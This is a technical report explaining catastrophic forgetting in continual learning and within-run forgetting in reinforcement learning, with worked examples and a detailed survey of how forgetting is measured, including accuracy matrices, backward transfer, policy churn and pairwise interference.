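# Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning and Episodic Forgetting in Reinforcement Learning

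## What is forgotten, and in which setting

Catastrophic forgetting is a large drop in a neural network's performance on earlier tasks when it trains on later ones. It is a central problem in continual learning, in which one model trains on a sequence of tasks or data distributions, usually without full access to the earlier data. A related loss occurs in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Even if the task never changes, the agent can lose behaviour late in training that it learned early on. This loss has several names in the literature, and we call it episodic forgetting here. Both kinds of forgetting occur because a network stores what it has learned in one shared set of weights, so a change made for one input can also change the output for another.

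### Training, tasks and policies

A neural network turns an input into an output using adjustable numbers called weights. Gradient training adjusts the weights in small steps. Each step computes the error on a small batch of examples and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces that error. Plain gradient training has no term for examples outside the current batch. This does little harm when every batch is a random sample of all the data, but a great deal when the data arrive in blocks.

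In supervised learning, a task is a set of inputs with correct outputs, such as images of handwritten digits and their labels. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2022) defines a task in reinforcement learning as a decision problem with a fixed set of states, available actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, and rewards. The agent's policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. An episode, or rollout, is one attempt at the task, from a start state to the end.

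Many agents also learn a value estimate, a prediction of the reward still to come if the agent carries on with its policy. The quantity to predict is the return

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …,

where R₁ is the next reward and γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward that comes 100 steps after another counts for about 37% as much.

The same terms apply to a language model. The prompt is the start state, the answer is the episode, and the policy is the model's probability distribution over answers. On-policy data are sampled from the current model, so each update also changes the data the model will train on next.

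### The 1989 finding

Early researchers expected new learning to disturb old learning somewhat. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) reports that Hinton and colleagues supposed in 1986 that the many small weight changes for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on previous tasks. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed in 1989 that new learning could disturb old learning far more than this.

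*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) gives the figures for their best-known experiment, which used single-digit addition. A network first learned the 17 sums that involve a one, from 1+1 to 9+1 and from 1+2 to 1+9. It then trained only on the 17 sums that involve a two. Within five learning trials, its accuracy on the ones had dropped from 100% to 20%. Five trials later it was 1%, and by 15 trials the network could not answer any of them. The effect was named "catastrophic" in contrast to forgetting in people, who forget a list of word pairs gradually after learning a conflicting list.

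Van de Ven and colleagues point out that the same network can learn both tasks if training mixes them, so the collapse comes from the order of the data rather than a shortage of capacity.

The networks of 1989 were tiny, and their behaviour is a poor guide to how severe forgetting is today. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that scale and pretraining have greatly reduced interference in language models without removing it. The usual sequence of pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning could not work if each stage wiped out the one before. Smaller losses persist, and a rising average can hide them. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (Li, Xu et al., 2025) found that between 6.1% and 16% of questions went from right in the base model to wrong after fine-tuning, even though overall scores improved.

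### Interference in a model with two weights

Interference is the change in error on one example that a training step on another example causes. A model with two weights is enough to show it. The model multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight and adds the results:

answer = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

Both weights start at zero, and the model is first trained on the input (1,0) with target 1. Only w₁ affects this answer, so only w₁ changes, and the weights end at (1,0). The model is then trained on the input (1,1) alone, with target 0. Its answer is initially 1, and both weights affect it equally, so gradient training lowers both by the same amount until their sum is zero, at (0.5, −0.5).

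| Stage | Weights | Answer to (1,0), target 1 | Answer to (1,1), target 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| After training on (1,0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| After training on (1,1) alone | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| A solution to both | (1, −1) | 1 | 0 |

The answer to the first input has halved, although the weights (1, −1) fit both examples exactly. Training on the second input stopped at (0.5, −0.5) because those weights already fit that input and were nearer to the starting weights. If training keeps alternating between the two inputs, the weights approach (1, −1), and the answer to (1, 0) at the end of each round is 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, approaching 1.

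The general rule for this model is short. Let e be the error on input B, meaning the answer minus the target, and let η be the step size. One gradient step on B (for half the squared error) changes the weights by −ηe·x_B, and therefore changes the answer to input A by

−ηe(x_A · x_B).

The term in brackets is the dot product, which measures how much the two inputs overlap. It is 1 for (1,0) and (1,1), and 0 for (1,0) and (0,1). The second pair is orthogonal, so training on one input does not change the model's answer to the other and causes no forgetting.

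Overlap can also help a model generalise. If the untrained model is first trained on (1,1) with target 1, the weights go to (0.5, 0.5), and the output for (1,0) rises from 0 to 0.5, halfway to its correct value, before any training on that input. This generalisation comes from the same dot product as the forgetting. French reports that early remedies which reduced overlap between internal representations reduced forgetting, but that this sort of sparse coding made networks generalise less well to new examples.

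In a deep network, interference between two examples depends on the gradients of the network's outputs rather than directly on the inputs. These gradients change as the weights change, so the interference can't be predicted from the data alone. In Atari games, training on one part of a game can either lower or raise the error on other parts. Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020), in *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*, took games that researchers had long treated as single tasks and divided each into segments by score. They trained the value network on one segment and tracked its prediction error in the others. In Pong, training on one segment generally reduced the error in all of them. In Montezuma's Revenge, which has many rooms and few rewards, training on any of the first five segments raised the error in the other four.

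### The two settings side by side

| | Sequence of supervised tasks | One reinforcement learning run on one task |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The task: its inputs, its correct outputs, or both | The agent's data, because its policy changes |
| Boundary | Often marked, sometimes gradual | None |
| Old data | Usually gone, apart from a small store | The environment or prompts remain, but the agent must produce the old behaviour again unless someone stored it |
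| What is forgotten | Performance on earlier tasks | Behaviour or value estimates from earlier episodes |

In continual learning, the order of the training data is set from outside the model. A standard benchmark, Split MNIST, divides a collection of handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each and presents them in turn. The difficulty depends on what information the model is given at test time. Van de Ven and colleagues distinguish task-incremental learning, where the model is told which task it faces, from domain-incremental learning, where the problem keeps its form but the inputs change, and class-incremental learning, where the model must also distinguish between classes introduced at different times. When the task is known, using a separate network for each task would prevent forgetting entirely, but nothing learned on one task would help with another. In "task-free" versions,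 one task gradually changes into the next, so methods cannot rely on task boundaries.

A reinforcement learning agent's actions affect the data it trains on. Kaplanis, Shanahan and Clopath (2018), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Complex Synapses*, explain that the data drift even on a single task because successive experiences resemble one another and the policy changes as the agent learns. For example, an agent that has learned to leave the first room of a game spends more time in the second, and so trains on more data from that room. A supervised learner could discard its network and train a new one on the final data. Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that this is not feasible for an agent, since current algorithms need data close to what the present policy would produce.

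The drift is harder to see in language models, because the prompts may be drawn at random from a fixed set throughout training. GRPO, for example, samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the answers are right, or all are wrong, the scores are equal and the prompt contributes nothing to the reward-based update. Prompts therefore enter and leave the effective training data as the model changes. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) describes how forgetting can then become permanent, because the model must sample a forgotten solution before it can recover it. With groups of eight, a model that solves a prompt half the time has a 99.6% chance of producing at least one right answer. If its success rate falls to one in a thousand, the chance is 0.8%, so the prompt rarely contributes to the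 update even though it is still in the dataset.

Shen and colleagues also tested whether the order of this self-made data is itself harmful. They collected the successful answers from reinforcement learning runs and fine-tuned the original model on them with ordinary supervised learning, once in the order in which the answers had appeared and once shuffled. Models trained in the original order forgot more in all six combinations of model and subject. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on programming problems, the average gap between the best success rate reached on each problem and the final one was 12.4 percentage points in the original order and 4.3 after shuffling. Models trained in the original order also reached higher peaks, which made up for the loss in two of the six cases, but in the other four they finished with lower accuracy. Since both versions used identical answers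 and settings, the difference must come from the order. The experiment does not measure how much of the forgetting in a live run comes from order, and none of the models had more than about 3 billion parameters.

A sequence of reinforcement learning tasks can show both kinds of forgetting. In one experiment by Kaplanis and colleagues, an agent moved around a 10-by-10 grid to collect a reward that switched between opposite corners every 10,000 episodes. The agent began each new task with a policy that led it away from the reward. Between switches, the task stayed the same, but the agent's data kept changing with its policy. Surveys tend to cover only the forgetting caused by task changes. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) equate forgetting in reinforcement learning with continual reinforcement learning and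 attribute it to shifts in states, actions, rewards and transition dynamics, which does not clearly cover an agent that regresses in an unchanged game.

Fine-tuning a pre-trained agent falls between the two settings. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* considers an agent that already has skills for states far from the start of its new task. The agent at first trains mostly on states near the start, and its skill in the distant states can decay before it reaches them. The agent learned that skill in an earlier stage of training, as in continual learning, but loses it because its own policy at first keeps it mostly near the start.

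### What "episodic forgetting" means

In this report, "episodic forgetting", which is not an established term, means losing behaviour or value estimates learned in earlier episodes of the same reinforcement learning run, while the task stays unchanged. Kaplanis and colleagues write about "within-task forgetting", and Fedus and colleagues about catastrophic interference within an environment. The "endogenous forgetting" of Shen and colleagues is somewhat broader because it includes the loss of abilities from pretraining. Li and colleagues use "temporal forgetting" for questions that the final model got wrong but an earlier checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) answered correctly. They counted such questions after both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and found that these made up as much as 25% of a benchmark on average.

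These differences concern concepts as well as vocabulary. In *Forgetting is Everywhere*, Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) observe that decades of study have produced no unified definition of forgetting. They argue for separating it entirely from performance, because a learner can lose knowledge without an immediate drop in its score. However, most of the evidence on both settings consists of scores and prediction errors, so this report defines forgetting in those terms.

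"Episodic forgetting" could also mean deleting stored episodes, since some agents keep an explicit memory outside the network's weights. *Two-Memory Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes episodic control, in which the agent keeps a table of the best return it has obtained from each action in each state and drops the least updated entry when the table is full. Yalnizyan-Carson and Richards (2022), in *Forgetting Enhances Episodic Control With Structured Memories*, found that an agent in a maze could discard a large share of its older memories without performing worse, provided the memories were suitably structured. Unlike a gradient step, which can change the network's outputs for inputs that nobody chose to forget, deleting a table entry leaves the other entries unchanged.

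### Stability and plasticity

A learner has to adapt to new data while keeping what it already knows, a conflict known as the stability–plasticity dilemma. In the two-weight model, freezing both weights after the first input would protect the old answer but make the new one impossible to learn. Freezing only w₁ would let w₂ fall to −1, which solves both examples, but the training procedure would need to know which weight to protect. If the second task had asked for a different answer to the same input (1,0), no weights could have satisfied both. In larger networks, van de Ven and colleagues note, methods that reduce forgetting often impair the learning of new information. Unrestricted training does not guarantee plasticity either, since a network that trains on many tasks in a row can gradually lose its ability to learn more. Khetarpal and colleagues doubt that an agent must stay good at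 every task it has ever seen, and give the example of someone who learned tennis when young and, without practice, plays it less well later in life. In reinforcement learning, the balance also affects exploration, because a policy held close to its old behaviour tries fewer new actions.

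## Measuring forgetting across a sequence of tasks

A single average score does not show how a model has balanced old tasks against new ones. As van de Ven and colleagues point out, a model that has forgotten an old task (0%) but learned a new one (100%) has the same 50% average as a model that still scores 100% on the old task but failed to learn the new one. Researchers therefore usually test the model on every task after every stage of training and keep all the scores.

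### The accuracy matrix

*Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) describes a procedure that much later work follows. The experimenter fixes an order for the T tasks and sets aside test examples for each. The experimenter then trains the model on one task at a time, testing it on all T tasks after each stage, including those it has not met yet. The scores form the accuracy matrix, in which R(i, j) is the accuracy on task j after training stage i. Testing the untrained network gives a baseline b(j) for each task.

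Here is an invented example with three tasks, each a choice between two classes, so that an untrained network scores about 50%.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| After stage 1 | 90 | 55 | 52 |
| After stage 2 | 92 | 93 | 60 |
| After stage 3 | 60 | 80 | 94 |

Average accuracy is the mean of the last row: (60 + 80 + 94)/3 = 78.

Backward transfer compares the final accuracy on each earlier task with the accuracy just after the model trained on it:

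backward transfer = average of R(T, j) − R(j, j) over tasks 1 to T−1.

In the example it is [(60 − 90) + (80 − 93)]/2 = −21.5. A negative value means that later training hurt performance on earlier tasks on average, and a positive value means that it helped.

Forward transfer measures what earlier training does for a task the model has not yet trained on:

forward transfer = average of R(j−1, j) − b(j) over tasks 2 to T.

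Here it is [(55 − 50) + (60 − 50)]/2 = 7.5.

A year later, Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, proposed measuring each loss from the highest accuracy the model had reached on the task at any earlier stage:

forgetting = average of [highest earlier R(i, j)] − R(T, j) over tasks 1 to T−1.

This gives [(92 − 60) + (93 − 80)]/2 = 22.5. Backward transfer has the opposite sign and is one point smaller in size, because accuracy on task 1 rose from 90 to 92 while the model was training on task 2. Task 1 therefore fell 32 points from its peak but only 30 from its first score, and averaging over two tasks halves that difference. The two measures are equal in size only if every earlier task peaks right after its own training stage; otherwise forgetting is larger. Chaudhry and colleagues prefer the maximum because backward transfer ignores everything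 that happens between a task's own stage and the end of training.

Taking the maximum can overstate forgetting when test scores are noisy. Suppose a model's true accuracy on a task never changes, but each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The highest of ten measurements will be about 1.5 points too high on average, so the forgetting score will tend to be positive even though the model forgot nothing. This bias grows with the number of stages, so small forgetting scores on long sequences are weak evidence of forgetting without repeated runs.

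Both summaries remain in use, but their names and signs vary. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026), for example, reports "negative backward transfer", which is the formula above with the sign reversed, so lower is better. Measuring error instead of accuracy also reverses the meaning of a positive value.

Testing only at the end of each stage can miss much of what happens within it. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato suggest adding rows to the matrix by testing more often, which turns each column into a learning curve. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on two sets of invented biographies, then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers overlapped with those of only one set. Recall of the other set collapsed early in fine-tuning, partly recovered as training continued, and then slowly declined.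 The model never saw the old facts again, so most of what it recovered must have survived the collapse. A single test could have suggested near-total loss, partial loss or slow decay, depending on its timing.

### Low forgetting from learning little

A model that never learned a task can't forget it. A forgetting score therefore needs a companion that measures how well the model learned each task in the first place. The simplest is learning accuracy, the average of the scores on the diagonal of the matrix. In the example it is (90 + 93 + 94)/3 = 92.3. Where a paper reports only average accuracy and backward transfer, a reader can work it out:

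learning accuracy = average accuracy − (T−1)/T × backward transfer.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained small networks on 20 tasks, with either one or five passes through each task's data. Each task consisted of handwritten digits rotated by a different angle.

| Training (scores in %) | Average accuracy, 1 pass | Backward transfer, 1 pass | Average accuracy, 5 passes | Backward transfer, 5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
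| One network, all tasks shuffled together | 83 | – | 89 | – |
| One network, tasks in sequence | 53 | −8 | 43 | −40 |
| A separate small network per task | 56 | 0 | 67 | 0 |

The sequentially trained network shows little forgetting with one pass partly because it learned less. Its learning accuracy, calculated from the formula, is about 61% with one pass and 81% with five. The extra passes also lowered its final accuracy by ten points. The separate networks forgot nothing, because no later task changed their weights, but even after five passes their accuracy was 22 points below that of the network trained on shuffled data. Each had a twentieth of the hidden units and was trained only on its own task's examples.

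*The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) avoids the same mistake by reporting forgetting as a relative drop. A fall from 20% to 10% and a fall from 90% to 80% are both ten points, but the first is half of the model's earlier score and the second is a ninth.

Chaudhry and colleagues use a stricter comparison. They call the inability to learn a new task intransigence, and measure it by training a reference model on the data from tasks 1 to k together and subtracting R(k, k) from its accuracy on task k. If the reference model scored 97% on task 3 in the example, intransigence for that task would be 3 points. Because stability and plasticity conflict, a method can score well on forgetting or intransigence and poorly on the other.

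Joint training also shows how much of a poor score comes from forgetting. Without this comparison, low scores caused by a hard benchmark can be mistaken for forgetting. In one experiment in the next part, a method scores only 38%, but joint training on the same data reaches no more than 50%.

### What the model knows at test time

A network trained on a sequence of tasks can pass one test and fail another, depending on what information it receives at test time. Split MNIST, which divides the ten digits into five pairs, can be run as a task-, domain- or class-incremental test. In the task-incremental version, the model is given the pair and only has to choose between its two digits. In the domain-incremental version, the model is not given the pair and has to classify the digit as the first or second of its pair. With the pairs 0–1, 2–3 and so on, this means distinguishing even digits from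 odd ones. In the class-incremental version, the model has to identify the digit from all ten.

van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, compared many methods on all three, keeping the networks and training as similar as possible. The table gives final accuracy for two of them and for two baselines. Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to weights that it estimates to be important for earlier tasks. Replay here means training again on 100 stored examples of each digit.

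| Method (final accuracy, %) | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training in sequence, no protection | 84.3 | 60.1 | 19.9 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 99.1 | 63.0 | 20.6 |
| Replay | 99.0 | 93.8 | 88.8 |
| Joint training on all tasks | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.2 |

Elastic weight consolidation and replay score almost the same on the task-incremental test, but replay scores 68 points higher on the class-incremental test. There, elastic weight consolidation does hardly better than no protection against forgetting. Its score is near 20%, about what a network would get if it recognised only the last two digits it had trained on.

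The class-incremental test is hard because the network must distinguish between classes that it never had to compare in training. A network may learn to tell 0 from 1 and later 2 from 3 without ever having to tell 1 from 2. Even perfect retention of both skills would not teach it that comparison. Naming the task at test time removes the need for the comparison. Chaudhry and colleagues note that in the extreme case, where each task has only one class, naming the task would identify the class.

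The choice of test should therefore depend on what information the system will have in use. A program that sorts photographs into a growing list of species needs the class-incremental test, since it won't be told at which stage of training it learned the species in a photograph. A vision system that must recognise the same objects in new lighting needs the domain-incremental test. The task-incremental test suits a system whose user selects the task, but methods should then be compared with a small separate network for each task, which is a stronger baseline than unprotected training. On Split CIFAR-100, a sequence of ten tasks with ten kinds of image each, such networks scored 76.8% in the task-incremental test, and only two of the eight other methods beat them.

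In the class-incremental version of the same benchmark, unprotected training scored 7.7%, replay 37.6% and joint training 49.8%. The joint baseline shows that replay closed more than two thirds of the gap between unprotected and joint training.

### The order of the tasks

Most task sequences have no natural order, and a result from one order may not hold for another. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of order in *What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?* They trained networks to predict where road users would be a short time later, using four road layouts as the tasks: an urban merge, a highway merge, intersections and roundabouts. They trained four methods three times in each of the 24 possible orders, for a total of 288 runs.

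Task order accounted for 65% to 91% of the variation in measures of backward transfer and of the error on each task just after learning it. The choice of method accounted for less than 4%. Almost all of the order effect came from which task was first. The urban merge had only 5,378 recorded trajectories, at most a tenth as many as any other task. Networks that started with it missed the true position by an average of 21.5 metres just after learning it, compared with 1.0 to 2.8 metres for the other starting tasks.

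That bad start made backward transfer look excellent. Once the networks had trained on the larger tasks, their error on the urban merge fell to about a metre, which produced average backward transfer scores equivalent to improvements of roughly 5 to 20 metres. Li and colleagues average backward transfer over every stage, which gives the first of four tasks a weight of 11/18. In Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's formula its weight would be a third, so the distortion would be smaller but still present. Final error does not depend on the first score in this way.

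Two of the orders differed only in their last two tasks, yet the ranking of the four methods by error on newly learned tasks was exactly reversed between them. The paper attributes this reversal mostly to chance. The rankings reflected differences in the first stage, when the task was the same in both orders, and in each order the gap between the best method and the runner-up was within the normal variation between runs. With only one run per order, researchers could easily have mistaken this noise for an effect of order.

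Among the 18 orders that began with another task, order explained only 19% to 40% of the variation, and for three of the four measures, differences between repeated runs explained more than order did. The headline figures therefore depend heavily on one undersized task. Still, *Mitigating Task-Order Sensitivity and Forgetting via Hierarchical Second-Order Consolidation* (2026) also found that final performance depended strongly on order across several datasets, and more so for some methods than for others. Testing every order soon becomes impractical, since ten tasks have more than 3.6 million possible orders. One compromise is to draw a new random order for each repeated run, as van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias did with 20 runs on Split MNIST and 10 on Split CIFAR-100. This averages over orders, but separating the effect of order from that of chance requires several runs per order.

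### Pre-trained models

Nobody can list all the tasks that a language model learned in pretraining, so its accuracy matrix has no complete set of columns. Researchers instead choose some benchmarks and compare scores before and after further training. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, use two numbers:

target-task gain = accuracy on the new task after training − accuracy before;

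non-target drop = average, over the other benchmarks, of accuracy before − accuracy after.

These measures have to be read together, for the same reason that forgetting and learning accuracy do. In the experiments, lowering the learning rate of supervised fine-tuning reduced the drop, but the model then failed to reach the same target performance.

The drop covers only the abilities that researchers chose to test. Chen and colleagues trained models on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, and used the tasks they had not trained on as non-target benchmarks. They also included a set of mathematics problems and, because fine-tuning often erodes safe behaviour, two safety tests. These benchmarks are a sensible choice for finding likely damage, but they would not show whether a model had become worse at, for example, translating Finnish.

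Averaging can also hide a loss on a benchmark in the set. If accuracy falls by ten points on one benchmark and rises by ten on another, the average drop is zero. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) therefore also reports the worst change in each training run, averaged over runs. Averaging over runs before taking the worst change can understate the loss in a single run. Suppose one run loses ten points in reading and none in logic, and another run does the reverse. Averaging first gives a loss of five points in each ability, so the worst loss is five. Taking the worst loss in each run first gives ten, which is what someone who trains a single model should expect.

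Gains and losses can cancel within one benchmark too. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue that this matters particularly for factual knowledge, since learning one fact does not make up for losing another. They compare a model's answers to each question before and after post-training. Forgetting is the share of all test questions that go from right to wrong, and backward transfer is the share that go from wrong to right. If both shares are 12%, accuracy stays the same despite the forgetting.

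Some of those changes come from guessing. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or picks one of the k options at random. With four options, wrong guesses are three times as common as lucky ones, so a model that gets 30% of questions wrong must have guessed another 10% correctly. To estimate how many right answers turn wrong by chance, they multiply the share of lucky guesses before training by the share of wrong answers afterwards. For a model that scores 70% both before and after training, this gives 0.10 × 0.30 = 3%, which reduces the forgetting in the example from 12% to 9%.

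This correction is probably too small if the model guesses on the same questions before and after training. A new guess on a question it first guessed correctly would be wrong 75% of the time, rather than 30%, so chance alone would turn 0.10 × 0.75 = 7.5% of answers from right to wrong. A direct check is to run the unchanged model twice with the same sampling settings and count how many answers differ.

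The same reasoning limits how much a model can forget. By this estimate, a model that scores 40% on four-option questions answers only 20% of them without guessing, so it can forget at most that 20%. Low forgetting is therefore weak evidence of retention when the original model did poorly on the benchmark.

A model can also seem to have lost knowledge when only the form of its answers has changed. Harmon and colleagues found that models trained heavily on code sometimes put the answer inside a Python program, or replied with a number where the test required the letter of an option. The amount of forgetting measured in these models depended heavily on the software that extracted their answers. Reading a sample of the newly wrong answers is an easy way to catch this.

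### Retention and relearning

All the measures so far concern retention, the performance that remains after further training. Psychologists have long also measured relearning, the time saved when someone learns the same material again. A network may score zero on an old task and still relearn it much faster than it learned it the first time.

Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton (2021), in *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?*, measured retention and relearning in the same networks. They split four classes of images into two tasks of two classes each. Training alternated between the tasks for four phases, starting with the first task. The network trained on one image at a time and moved to the next phase once its running accuracy had stayed at 90% for five consecutive steps. They measured retention as the network's accuracy on the first task at the end of phase 2, and relearning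 as the length of phase 1 relative to that of phase 3.

The experiment compared four optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes. Plain gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its current gradient. Momentum adds a running average of earlier steps. RMSProp scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, and Adam combines momentum with this scaling.

On MNIST digits, RMSProp retained far more of the first task than the other three optimizers, but plain gradient descent relearned it fastest. Which optimizer looked best therefore depended on whether retention or relearning was measured. On Fashion MNIST, which has pictures of clothing, retention was below 0.001 for all four optimizers, too low to distinguish them. Relearning speed still differed between them and showed the same trend as on the digits. Adam did particularly badly throughout.

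The networks were shallow and the tasks easy, so these results are a poor basis for choosing an optimizer for a large model. They are useful because they show that switching between two reasonable measures of forgetting can reverse the ranking of optimizers, and the paper therefore recommends reporting both. The relearning measure also has a weakness, since an optimizer that was slow in phase 1 has more time to save in phase 3. Papers should therefore report the lengths of both phases alongside the ratio.

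A network with a retention score of almost zero may still retain something of the earlier task. Random guessing among four classes would have scored 0.25, so a network scoring below 0.001 was consistently choosing wrong answers, presumably the classes it had just learned. Measures based on the probabilities the model assigns to each answer can show differences that accuracy misses. Anwar, Wagner and colleagues (2026) propose six such measures in *The Gentle Collapse*, including the rank the model gives to the correct label. Among image classes with 0% accuracy, the middle half of the values on one of these measures ranged from 0.32 to 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1.

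Fast relearning is also ambiguous, because the model may be recovering old knowledge or simply learning the same examples again with better features. Retraining on part of the old data and testing on the rest can tell these apart. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) used this test on a model that had learned facts about 100,000 fictional people and how to answer questions about them. When the model then trained on 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. Zheng, Cai and colleagues took copies of the model saved at different points in this training, retrained each briefly on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the held-out questions returned to nearly 100% for copies from the first 150 steps, and to 96% for the copy from the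 end of training. Because the facts are invented and unrelated to each other, the retraining half could not have taught the model the answers to the test half. The model must still have stored those answers but lost the ability to produce them when asked.

Measuring retention and relearning requires separate tasks and a rule for deciding when the model has mastered each. A single reinforcement learning run on one task has neither, so for that setting Ashley and colleagues measured interference between pairs of examples instead.

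## Measuring forgetting within one reinforcement learning run

A single run on one task is not divided into stages, so its results cannot fill an accuracy matrix. The agent may get better at one part of a game while getting worse at another, and nothing marks when it has mastered either part.

Most experimenters watch a reward curve, which averages over the situations that the current policy reaches, and those situations change during training. If the agent stops entering a room, its skill there can decay without affecting the curve. The average can also fall without any forgetting, because the agent has started reaching a harder room. To avoid these problems, experimenters usually test successive copies of the network on a fixed set of states or prompts. The measures that need the least computation only require running the network on those states, while the most demanding take hundreds of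 sampled answers to every prompt at every checkpoint.

### Policy churn

Many game-playing agents estimate the value of each action in a state and usually take the action with the highest estimate, called the greedy action. Policy churn is the rate at which training updates change these choices. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, define the change between two policies π and π′ in a state s as

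W(s) = ½ Σₐ |π(a|s) − π′(a|s)|,

and average it over states from the agent's store of past experience. If both policies always take the greedy action, W(s) is 1 where that action differs and 0 elsewhere, so the average is the fraction of states in which the choice has changed. The measurement costs very little, because these agents already keep a slightly older copy of their network for use in training.

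On 15 Atari games, a single update changed the greedy action in about 9% of states for DoubleDQN and about 6% for R2D2, both standard agents. Each DoubleDQN update used only 32 recorded steps of play. Schaul and colleagues also asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the greedy action in 10% of states. The median answer was 1,000, but the true figure is about one.

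Churn is not the same as forgetting. Late in training, when the agents' scores had stopped changing, each update still changed the greedy action in about 5% of states. If none of those changes were reversed, fewer than 1% of states would keep the same greedy action for 100 updates. Since the scores held steady, most of the changes must have been undone or made little difference to the score. Some churn may be useful because it leads the agent to try more actions.

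Churn also does not measure drift in the agent's data. It stayed high when Schaul and colleagues continued training on a fixed stream of data from one frozen policy, and dropped sharply only when they replaced the deep network with a linear model. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) narrows the definition to states outside the current training batch, which separates side effects from intended changes, and applies it to value estimates as well as actions. Even with this definition, churn shows only that the agent's outputs have changed, so an experimenter must also know that the new outputs are worse before calling the change forgetting.

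### Activation overlap and pairwise interference

Activation overlap measures how far two inputs use the same hidden units, the intermediate values that a network computes between input and output. For a network with n hidden units, where hᵢ(a) is the activation of unit i on input a,

overlap(a, b) = (1/n) Σᵢ hᵢ(a) hᵢ(b).

French proposed the idea in 1991, but took the smaller of each unit's two activations, whereas Ashley and colleagues multiply them. The measure is based on the theory that shared units cause forgetting.

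Pairwise interference tests the effect directly. The experimenter copies the network, takes one training step on example b and records how the error J on example a changes:

PI(a, b) = J(a) after the step on b − J(a) before it.

Positive pairwise interference means that learning b made a worse. In the two-weight model, suppose training has fitted the input (1,0) to its target of 1. A step of size 0.1 on (1,1) with target 0 lowers the output for (1,0) from 1 to 0.9, so its squared error rises from 0 to 0.01. If the model is instead untrained and the target for (1,1) is 1, a step of the same size raises the output for (1,0) from 0 to 0.1, and its squared error falls from 1 to 0.81. Pairwise interference is +0.01 in the first case and −0.19 in the second, although the inputs overlap equally in both.

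Activation overlap has the same limitation. In a network with a single linear output, it is proportional to the part of the interference that passes through the output weights. It does not account for the weights in earlier layers or for the size and direction of the error on b.

Ashley and colleagues compared the two measures on two small control problems. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In Acrobot, a double pendulum must swing its tip above a line. A fixed rule chose the actions, and the network only learned to predict how many steps remained. The researchers ran each of the four optimizers from the previous part 500 times. They averaged each measure over all pairs of states from a fixed set, which had 36 grid points for Mountain Car and 180 random states for Acrobot. The table ranks the optimizers at the end of training, with 1 for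 the least overlap or interference.

| | Plain gradient descent | Momentum | RMSProp | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, activation overlap | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Mountain Car, pairwise interference | 4 | 1= | 3 | 1= |
| Acrobot, activation overlap | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Acrobot, pairwise interference | 2 | 1 | 3= | 3= |

The measures often give different rankings of the optimizers. In Acrobot, Momentum has the most overlap but the least interference. In Mountain Car, Adam comes last on one measure and joint first on the other.

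Ashley and colleagues recommend measuring at least pairwise interference in a single run. They base this on the image tasks, where they could also measure retention and relearning. On handwritten digits, pairwise interference ranked the optimizers in almost the same order as relearning did. Activation overlap ranked momentum joint best, although momentum was joint worst on retention. The recommendation therefore extends a supervised learning result to reinforcement learning, where they had no independent measure of forgetting to check it against. Low interference also doesn't indicate good learning. In Acrobot, RMSProp predicted the values best by a clear margin but tied for the most interference.

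A fixed rule chose the actions in these experiments, so they did not include the drift that a changing policy causes. Ashley and colleagues leave open how to measure forgetting when the agent chooses its own actions. This is hard partly because the correct value of a state depends on what the agent will do next. When the policy improves, the old value becomes wrong, so changing the estimate is learning rather than forgetting.

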